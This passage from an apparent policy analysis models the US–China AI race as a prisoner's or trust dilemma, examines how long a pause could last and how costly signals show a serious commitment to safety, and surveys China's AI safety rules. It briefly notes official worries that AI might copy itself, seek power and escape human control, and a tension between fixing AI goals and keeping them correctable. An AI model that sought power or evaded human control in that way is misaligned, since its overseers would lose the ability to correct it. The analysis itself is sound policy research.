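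Abraham and colleagues find that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma (a stag hunt), despite the title of their report. In their model, the country that builds AGI first gets A, the other gets B, and both bear a cost c if either accelerates. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is a trust dilemma, and their payoffs imply a trust threshold equal to the gain divided by c. For example, if being first is worth 10 more than being second and accelerating alone raises the chance from 50% to 80%, the gain is 3. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 2, a trust dilemma with a threshold of 0.75 if c is 4, and a trust dilemma with a threshold of 0.3 if c is 10.

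They also let the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if careful development earns good returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because a country that cheats has more future benefits to lose. When AGI seems close, the threat of later retaliation does little to deter cheating. In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

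A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler test. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get a payoff of 0. A side that builds alone either wins or causes doom. The race is a trust dilemma if building alone is worth less than 0 on average. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom has to be above 50% for that to be true. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make winning worth far more to that leader.

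In this model, fear of losing never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that builds alone cannot lose to its rival. But fear does raise the amount of trust a country needs. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9, and the chance of doom is 20%. If losing to the rival is worth −1, a country needs to be at least 44% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If losing is as bad as doom, it needs to be at least 80% confident. An official who dreads Chinese dominance may therefore be right to demand much more assurance, but wrong to say that no assurance could be enough.

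That conclusion depends on what restraint means. In the LessWrong model, a pause means nobody builds superintelligence, so neither country loses the race. In the RAND model, both countries keep developing AI more carefully, and one of them still comes second. The more a country fears coming second, the more reason it has to exploit its rival's caution, and a strong enough fear can produce a prisoner's dilemma. Slower development by both sides may therefore be harder to agree on than a complete stop, even though each side would give up less.

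Roussel and colleagues also model a contest that one country eventually wins. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a winner that paused never does. Suppose the winner gets all the benefit, the countries are evenly matched, and both are fairly certain what superintelligence would require. Under the model's formulas, both countries race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit, the trust dilemma begins at about 0.8 times.

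In an unequal contest, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". This happens, for example, if the leader would win 90% of the time when both behave alike and the cost is between about 1 and 3.7. More trust would not help, because the follower would race even if it were sure that the leader had stopped.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors who continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Both face a risk of disaster when the more advanced competitor gets ahead of that knowledge. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which each side responds only to current capabilities and safety. Racing is the only such equilibrium when the risk is low, racing and pacing are both equilibria when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. Faster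 progress in safety favours pacing, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. The competitors in the model are profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

The dispute is therefore about whether racing against a restrained rival is worth the risk. Anyone who thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma must believe that it is, which is more plausible if a catastrophe is unlikely, if speed greatly improves the chance of winning, or if leaders value victory so highly that they would risk everything for it. Those who think it is a trust dilemma must believe that even an unopposed race is too dangerous to be worth winning. Nobody has measured these quantities, so confident claims that the race is one game or the other go beyond the evidence.

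The two governments may also disagree about the risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues assume that both see them the same way, and stress that cooperation needs common knowledge of the dangers. If Washington thinks racing alone would be disastrous and Beijing thinks it would be highly advantageous, Washington is in a trust dilemma with a partner that will cheat. Beijing's seriousness about safety can therefore help Washington judge whether Beijing would return restraint. If Beijing makes real sacrifices to avoid losing control of AI, that is evidence that it values racing alone (T) less than mutual restraint (R), and so would hold back if Washington did.

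### What a country gains by breaking out

Even two countries that prefer restraint have to worry about breakout, in which one leaves or cheats on the agreement to gain a lead before the other can respond. The temptation depends on how large the lead would be, how fast the other side would notice, and how quickly it could restart its own programme.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put these considerations into one condition. They study AI chips with tamper-resistant processors that could prove, or limit, what their owners do with them. Give the agreement a value of 1 to each side. Let U be the value of winning a race, k the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and f the chance that the first country to defect goes on to win. Defeat and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither side gains by defecting if

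U(1 − k)f < 1

With U at 1.5 and k at 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as f is below 0.74. To find cheating worthwhile, a country would need to think it gave almost three-to-one odds of winning. With U at 2, the limit on f falls to 0.56, so the result depends heavily on how much better than the agreement each side thinks victory would be. If k is above 1 − 1/U, cheating is never worthwhile, however large the lead. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold for k as 1/U, which agrees with their own condition only when U is 2.

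The type of agreement affects f. Under a verification-only agreement, the chips report what they are doing but do not prevent violations. The other side can respond soon after a violation, which keeps f near one half. But both countries own large stocks of unrestricted chips, and they can turn all of them to forbidden work at once if the agreement collapses. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and warn that it could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race.

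Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work. This makes cheating much harder, but a country that got around the restrictions could run that work while its rival's chips were still locked, so f could be much higher. Its advantage would grow slowly if it had to tamper with each chip by hand, but a software flaw could unlock many chips at once. An agreement that is harder to break can therefore be less stable, because a successful violation brings a larger lead.

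The same condition shows when a leading country would refuse to sign. If U were 1.5 and k were 0.1, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would stay out, since the race would be worth 1.08 to it and the agreement 1. It would join if k were above about 0.17, or if the weaker country offered concessions worth a little more than 0.08. The condition treats defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, but, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most states would rather lose to other people than to a machine. That makes racing more attractive than their condition implies, and these agreements probably less stable.

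Secrecy inside laboratories also raises the gain from breakout. In one version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let each competitor hide new capabilities until it deploys them. A longer delay lets a competitor build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The equivalent between the United States and China would be a model that a laboratory uses for its own research but does not release.

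### A pause that becomes harder to protect

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause can last if each country must be able to respond to a secret advance by the other. Chips and data centres keep accumulating while research is paused, so a country that starts cheating late in the pause moves faster than one that starts early. Gan has in mind Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

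Capability in Gan's model ranges from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country gets from the first to the second in 18 months, using half its compute for capability research and 5% for safety research. Compute doubles every six months. Using a powerful AI is dangerous, and training a stronger one adds to the danger. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Gan sets the overall level of danger so that the leader's full-speed development would end in catastrophe 75% of the time.

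The second country is six months behind. At first, 81% of its progress comes from knowledge that reaches it from the leader (diffusion), and the rest from its own research. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that stopped. The follower's safety programme adds knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. Gan assumes that rate rather than basing it on evidence about China, and treats leader and follower as generic roles.

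If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety work, the chance falls to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause for that long. The follower's cooperation therefore adds little in the first year, but it matters because it allows a longer pause. The follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3%.

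These results assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If the follower also finishes its development, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, and the follower's safety work matters far more. A 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe if the follower learns at half the leader's normal rate, and 62% if it learns at the full rate.

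To test whether the countries would keep an agreement, Gan gives each payoffs that correspond to R = 2.5, T = 3.2, P = 1 and S = 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%. The follower's cheating must be discovered before it catches up with the paused leader. The less time the follower needs to catch up, the more intensive the monitoring must be to give the same chance of discovery. Each country would pay for monitoring only up to the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint. With the costs Gan assumes, the agreement can work only if the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up.

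It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year of full compliance, and 5.74 months after two, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The limit comes at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause, but that date changes a lot under different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
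| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, after which the scheduled restart comes before a cheat could catch up |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

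Even before the limit, an agreement with only the minimum monitoring needed would be fragile. At a 32% chance of discovery, a country does as well by complying as by cheating only if it is certain that its rival will comply, so the trust threshold is 1. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either country would pay for gives a 49% chance of discovery, which lowers the threshold to about 0.36 under Gan's payoffs. But the cost of that much monitoring would equal each country's entire gain from the agreement. Two rivals with little trust would have to accept a smaller benefit or a shorter pause.

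### Safety research as a term of the agreement

The last row of the table shows what happens if the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking compliance. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game, which lowers the assumed risk under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%.

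Restraint is then worth 2.6 to each country instead of 2.5. Cheating is less attractive by comparison, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so the agreement can work with a shorter warning. It holds as long as the follower would need at least 5.44 months to catch up, so it lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The extra months disappear if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

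The commitment helps because a careful partner makes the agreement worth more to both sides. It does not slow down a country that cheats, since safety research has no effect on the speed of capability research in the model. A country can therefore negotiate and check how seriously its rival takes safety, as well as estimate it from outside. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because Gan applies a reduction from a simulation to a number that was itself assumed.

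### Close rivals and empty threats

A smaller lead leaves less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries are equal, one that cheats is ahead at once, so whether the agreement can work depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, the agreement cannot start, given the assumed cost of monitoring. If a lead must reach 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

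If a follower has a seventh of the leader's compute (roughly China's position) and is six months behind, Gan's formula for catching up without diffusion gives a catch-up time of about ten months at the start of a pause. An agreement could then last until about month 8. With a three-month lag, the catch-up time is about six months, which is too short for the agreement to start. Diffusion would shorten both times. These estimates are rough because the model's pause begins with AI that has already automated machine-learning engineering, but they suggest that the small leads in current comparisons would leave a pause with little margin unless monitoring were cheap.

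The threat to restart also has to be believable. In Gan's game, the risk of catastrophe in a mutual race is 40%, half the level in the takeoff simulation. At the simulation's 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. S would exceed P, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. A race would become safe enough for the threat to be credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement could work only from then until month 10.4.

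If the leader's full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to retaliate would be credible immediately. But the countries would gain so little from restraint that they would stop paying for enough monitoring almost at once. Greater danger does not always make an agreement easier to keep, although the simpler models suggest it does. Restraint is worthwhile only if there is some danger, but too much makes the honest country unwilling to retaliate.

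Gan acknowledges how much the dates depend on assumptions. The model's figures for how much the two governments value survival and control are not based on evidence. The leader's own opportunity to cheat is fixed at 12 months, and if it shrank as compute grew, the agreement could end at month 12.4. Because the game covers one review period at a time, it leaves out renegotiation and the prospect of future cooperation, either of which might help the agreement last. It also omits false alarms and secret monitoring, which might undermine it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so the model shows when two countries could keep a pause, but not that they would.

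Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. In the simulation, though, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to reach the most advanced AI, at month 39.6. If only that final result mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating. The dates therefore apply if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because a country could exploit it before either side reached the most advanced AI. The only drawback of monitoring included in the calculation is the resources it uses. A government that also feared exposing military secrets might refuse an agreement that would be worth accepting under the model's assumptions.

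## How to tell a real safety commitment from talk

Whether a rival would match another country's restraint depends on preferences that outsiders cannot see. Asking its government helps little, because a government that plans to race has good reason to give the same answer as one that doesn't. In the earlier example, a mutual race was worth 2 to each country and mutual restraint was worth 10. Suppose a state's declaration about safety persuades the other country to hold back when it would otherwise have raced. A trustworthy state then holds back too, and gains 8 as its payoff rises from 2 to 10. A state that prefers to exploit the other's restraint races and receives T, which is 11, so it gains 9. The insincere state therefore has slightly more reason to make the declaration.

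Yarhi-Milo writes in *In the Eye of the Beholder* that many scholars conclude observers should ignore "cheap talk", meaning actions that require no sacrifice, because benign and malign states can both take them.

However, Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that threats can convey information even when they take no money or effort to make. Because a threat may dangerously change how other states see the one making it, only a sufficiently resolved state will make one. A promise of caution carries no such danger, since looking harmless usually gets a state better treatment whether or not it is harmless. By Trager's logic, a government that admitted to a serious accident in one of its own laboratories would be more believable than one that promised to avoid accidents.

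### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an action that an insincere state would lose too much by imitating. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that voters or others would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and tying their hands serves them better on average than sinking costs but creates a greater risk of war.

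In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more mechanisms by asking when a state bears a signal's cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies all four to AI.

| Kind | When the state pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
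| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Licensing rules for algorithms, or large test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start | It can recover some of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

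Real measures often mix these kinds. A testing centre is a sunk cost when a government builds it and an installment cost while the government pays its staff.

Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. The threat's cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only at a cost of 10, while reducible costs also did so at 2. Governments may judge promises of restraint differently from how these participants judged threats. If they judge them the same way, a small safety budget won't make a country's promise more believable.

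A large budget might not persuade anyone either. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) explains that sending a signal has to harm a dishonest state, though not necessarily an honest one. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects that Kydd's model predicts.

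A law that blocks the release of unsafe models could help distinguish a state that is serious about safety from one that is not. It would barely slow a state that already planned to test its models, but it would considerably slow one that planned to skip the tests. Funding an expensive research institute would distinguish them less well, because both states could pay for it and carry on as planned.

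### How far the evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a government should learn from a signal. Let p be its belief that the rival is serious about safety, s the share of serious states that would send the signal, and u the share of unserious states that would. After seeing the signal, the government's belief should be

ps / (ps + (1 − p)u)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.4, and that 80% of serious states and 60% of unserious ones would declare a commitment to AI safety. Out of 100 possible rivals, 32 serious states and 36 unserious ones would declare it, so a declaration raises the probability that a rival is serious from 0.4 to 32/68, or 0.47. Now suppose that 50% of serious states and 10% of unserious ones would adopt a law that blocks unsafe releases. Then 20 serious states and 6 unserious ones would adopt it, so the law raises the probability from 0.4 to 20/26,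 or 0.77.

| What the government observes | Share of serious states | Share of unserious states | Belief that the rival is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration | 80% | 60% | 0.47 |
| No declaration | 20% | 40% | 0.25 |
| A law that blocks unsafe releases | 50% | 10% | 0.77 |
| No such law | 50% | 90% | 0.27 |

The trust threshold was 0.67 for a country that could catch only a fifth of cheating in time. Of the law and the declaration, only the law raises the government's belief that its rival is serious above that threshold. A government that starts at 0.4 needs evidence at least three times as common among serious states as among unserious ones to reach it. Four declarations would be enough if they were independent, but a state that makes one insincere declaration will probably make another. A refusal to make any declaration would be more informative than a single declaration, because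 it lowers the belief to 0.25.

However, the threshold applies to the chance that the rival will hold back, and a serious state may still race out of fear. If 80% of serious states and 10% of unserious ones would hold back, a 0.77 chance that the rival is serious gives only a 0.64 chance that it will hold back. That is just below the threshold, even after the law.

### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

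Costly signals can fail if the gain from deception is large enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study an extreme case in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. A rival may attack first if it expects the United States to use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. The United States therefore wants to show that it would not use the advantage.

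Their model has two players, State A (the leader) and State B (the rival). A is either restrained or aggressive. Only A knows which, though both know the odds. The game has three steps:

1. A chooses a signal and how much it will cost.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war would cost each side c.
3. If B has not attacked, A gains the decisive advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

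An aggressive A gains V from using the advantage, while a restrained A gains nothing. Using it harms B more than a war would. If A doesn't use it, both sides get 0, minus anything lost by sending the signal.

Suppose the cost of war, c, is 4 and the value of dominance, V, is 10. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to 4 to send a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive A would accept up to 14, because it would both avoid the war and gain dominance. Sunk costs therefore cannot distinguish the two, since an aggressive state would accept any cost a restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

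Tied hands and reducible costs are more useful, because A loses the money or reputation at stake only if it uses its advantage. If that penalty is at least 10, even an aggressive A does no better by using the advantage, so B has no need to attack, even though it still doesn't know which kind of state A is.

These two signals reveal A's type only if an aggressive A finds leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as war, perhaps because it expects B to catch up later. With the numbers above, the penalty must also be at least 14. An aggressive A would then accept war rather than send the signal, so B could trust a state that did send it.

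Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be this large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments would have little power to punish a country that dominated them. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

A's intentions may also change between the signal and the decision. If B would lose 20 to an aggressive A and 4 in a war, B should attack when it sees more than a 20% chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive. Patell and Guest apply this result to the case in which tied hands restrain both types, but there a change of type does harm only if the gain comes to exceed the penalty, as it could under new leaders who value dominance more.

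Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, since each would probably be too weak alone. The United States could keep up regular diplomacy, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action, and more oversight of secret weapons programmes. Some of these steps could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might make other countries think such weapons were close.

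A more speculative proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked another country. This would be a reducible cost, and the United States could make it as large as needed to convince the rival. However, an aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force.

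Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to demonstrate to a rival that is certain the United States will gain the advantage. They think it is more feasible if the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible or that the United States would want to use it. Reassurance then only needs to keep the rival's fear below the point at which the rival would attack. Their formal model treats the advantage as certain, so this more hopeful conclusion rests partly on informal argument.

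### Care about accidents and restraint in using power

A state can be careful about accidents without being restrained in how it uses power. A government that wants to dominate its neighbours has good reason to test its AI thoroughly, because it needs systems that obey. A government with no such ambition might still let its companies take terrible risks.

In the calculation for one country, b is the chance that a rival's victory ends in catastrophe, and v is the value to that country of the rival winning safely. A careful rival has a low b. A restrained rival has a high v because its safe victory would be less bad for the other country. A law on testing is mainly evidence about b, while a limit on first strikes is mainly evidence about v. A Chinese official who learned that American laboratories had excellent safety teams would still not know what Washington planned to do with their models.

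Paying researchers to make AI models follow their specifications suggests that a state is trying to prevent accidents. It does little to show restraint, however, because developers and governments already want such models, as Patell and Guest note.

Preventing attacks can also conflict with preventing accidents. To guarantee that its AI would never help to attack another country, a state would have to ensure that each system passed this refusal on to its successors. That would probably mean making the systems' goals hard to change, but many researchers regard the ability to change them as a basic protection against accidents.

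### Why a costly act can still mislead

A rival's behaviour may change as its power grows. Yoder argues that a rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its aims, because open hostility could provoke others to stop its rise. China's cooperation with American-led institutions in the early 2000s could have reflected benign aims or a decision to wait for a better moment. A country that is behind in AI may likewise support safety rules that it would drop if it took the lead.

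According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, which is why powerful states need a reputation for restraint. If so, American promises about AI will become harder to believe as the United States gets further ahead.

Secret programmes are another problem, because a government could hold its companies to strict rules but exempt its armed forces. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to know that no powerful systems exist beyond those it has been shown. Open sources give outsiders a partial view. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examined the Chinese military's requests for proposals and found that it wanted AI for every domain of warfare, including systems to support targeting decisions. Such requests show what an army wants to buy, but not how safe the finished systems are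 or whether it has others it never advertised.

A state may also make a sacrifice for reasons that have nothing to do with severe risks. Yoder lists four possible reasons for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. These matter to the United States to very different degrees, and a state with hostile aims will claim whichever motive alarms its rival least. A law requiring tests before an AI model's release is similarly ambiguous, because it could be meant to prevent a catastrophe or to control political content. Suppose the political motive leads 40% of unserious states to adopt the law in the earlier example, instead of 10%. The law then raises the belief only from 0.4 to 0.45, less than the declaration did.

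*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists three things to consider about any signal: how easily an actor could fake it, how its meaning depends on context, and how that meaning shifts over time, especially under perverse incentives. For example, if a government learns that foreign analysts count its safety laws, it might pass more of them and enforce them less.

The absence of a signal can also mislead. Yoder finds that even states with good intentions often avoid cooperative gestures because these leave them exposed. A serious government might put off a strict law for fear that it would slow AI development at home and let a rival pull ahead. If only 20% of serious states would adopt the law, rather than 50%, its absence should lower the estimated probability that the government is serious from 0.4 to 0.37, rather than to 0.27.

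A country's companies can send signals that its government did not intend. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Foreign observers may still treat a company's conduct as state policy. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A reckless release by one American company could therefore damage Washington's credibility, even if the government opposed the release.

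### What a third-party observer adds

Governments are biased judges of this evidence. Yarhi-Milo finds that political leaders often interpret an adversary through their own theories and needs, sometimes ignoring costly signals and paying more attention to vivid personal impressions. Intelligence agencies concentrate on the adversary's military inventory, which may reveal little about how the adversary handles the risks of commercial AI.

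A researcher or institute outside both governments has no policy to defend and could correct some of these errors. Such an observer may be able to read technical standards in the original language and judge whether a safety test would detect anything dangerous. In a study of Chinese military thinking about AI, CSET argued that high-level plans are poor indicators of practice, so it read what officers, engineers and academics wrote about their work. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* describes official documents as more useful, because they can clarify the Communist Party's priorities and coordinate officials' actions. An observer who reads both kinds of source can check whether the people doing the work are following the plan.

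The main difficulty in judging a rival's commitment is getting access to evidence. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) reports that journalists were struggling to get visas, that American researchers faced more obstacles to field work, and that police had investigated and even detained non-governmental analysts. Beijing had also restricted several essential databases. The historian Odd Arne Westad judged in 2023 that insight into decision-making in Beijing was harder to get than at any time in the previous 50 years. Published laws remain easy to find, so an honest observer may give them too much weight. Outside observers cannot see classified work in either China or the United States.

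Analysts and institutes outside both governments are not necessarily independent either. An analyst who needs another visa has a reason to be tactful. An institute funded by a defence ministry may find it easier to report threats, and one funded by an AI company may prefer findings that support the company's position on regulation.

An observer's verdict on whether a state is serious about safety can be treated as evidence, which is weaker the more likely the observer was to give that verdict anyway. A sympathetic observer might call 95% of serious states serious, but also 80% of unserious ones. If we start out 40% confident that a state is serious, this observer's approval raises our confidence only to 44%. Approval from a sceptic who would call 40% of serious states and 5% of unserious ones serious raises it to 84%. Criticism is stronger evidence when it comes from the sympathetic observer,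 whose negative verdict lowers our confidence from 40% to 14%, while the sceptic's lowers it only to 30%.

A reader can rarely measure how an observer tends to judge, but the observer's earlier verdicts and funding give some indication. A judgement of a state's commitment to safety is more useful if the observer names the danger it concerns, relies on acts that required the state to give something up, and explains what evidence would have led to the opposite conclusion. Agreement among several observers adds little if they all read the same published laws, and much more if one studied companies' tests while another interviewed regulators. An old judgement may describe leaders who have since left office. Even a good observer is more reliable about whether regulators have ever blocked a release, which is a matter of record, than about whether the government would keep to a pause while its rival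 seemed to be cheating, which is a prediction.

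## What outside observers find about China's safety effort

By late 2026, outsiders could judge China's safety effort from official statements, binding rules, test results, company disclosures and counts of research papers. Statements are the easiest to find. There is much less evidence of what Chinese companies test for or give up for safety, though it grew quickly that autumn.

### What officials have said

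In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Communist Party sets long-term policy, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". An analyst told the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, that this was the first direct reference at such a high level to AI safety in the sense of public safety. It was unclear what the system would do. A month later, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

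In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It was his first appearance at the conference, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. He used almost the same words in Washington in September. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) asks whose control he meant.

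The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of the risks. TC260, a national standards committee, has issued a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The Reuters report traced the wording on loss of control through the first two versions, and the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further than either.

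| Version | What it adds about loss of control |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| September 2025 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first, and preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance |
| September 2026 | AI already shows signs of improving itself, so people should watch whether it will outrun their foresight and control |

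*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes the newest version as adding loss of control, but that scenario dates from 2024. The bigger change in 2026 concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions and now have their own long appendix. The same document calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance. It also describes preventing risks as the starting point and the goal, and does not specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

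Many of those who would have to follow the framework helped write it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version's acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei alongside the country's most influential state-linked technical organisations. It took this breadth as a sign that the text might become a basis for later policy. Companies also worked on the third version, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of its release. Their involvement makes the framework more likely to influence engineers, but less likely to include requirements that would hurt the companies.

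No company has to obey the framework. In a state television interview that 华侨网 reprints in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick regulators can measure companies against, and says following it may win customers' trust. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC prefers to maintain its influence through these yearly updates and is in no hurry to pass new binding laws.

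The China Media Project noted that an official commentary on the 2025 version gives a second motive for the framework, which is to win international trust so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. Another commentary, on the regulator's website, refers to risks that threaten human survival. Both motives may be genuine. But a government that cared only about exports would have published much the same document, so the framework alone is weak evidence that China takes safety seriously.

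Other official texts rank loss of control lower. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a safety report. According to AI Safety in China, the report treats loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, opened his September 2026 essay with political security. Lee highlights Chen's warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more home-grown technology, but not slower development.

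### What the rules require

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world. Companies must register their models and have them tested, following technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. The system began as a way to control information, but three newer sets of rules go well beyond that.

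One is an end-to-end system for labelling AI-generated content. Labels help people recognise fabricated pictures and news, but do nothing to stop a capable system from evading its operators.

Another covers companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for all minors. The regulator dropped or weakened several other requirements from its draft. These rules show that regulators will restrict a popular product to address a real harm, though not a catastrophic one.

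The rules on agents come closest to the risks that matter for a decision to race. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines in which they told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour, and at recovering from it. They named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and said that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. A standards body has since published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments but do not provide for the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has called for.

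Lee writes that the risk of breaking a current rule, especially one on politically sensitive content, usually constrains a Chinese company more than the dangerous capabilities it might reach in future, because a violation can endanger its business. A test by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supports this. It found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot seems to have focused on what the regulator would check. Companies would probably respond just as carefully to a strict test for loss of control if the state imposed one.

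Sheehan adds that China built its rules without dramatically slowing innovation. That is a success for the regulators, but it limits how much we can infer from the rules about how seriously China takes safety, since China has so far given up little speed for them.

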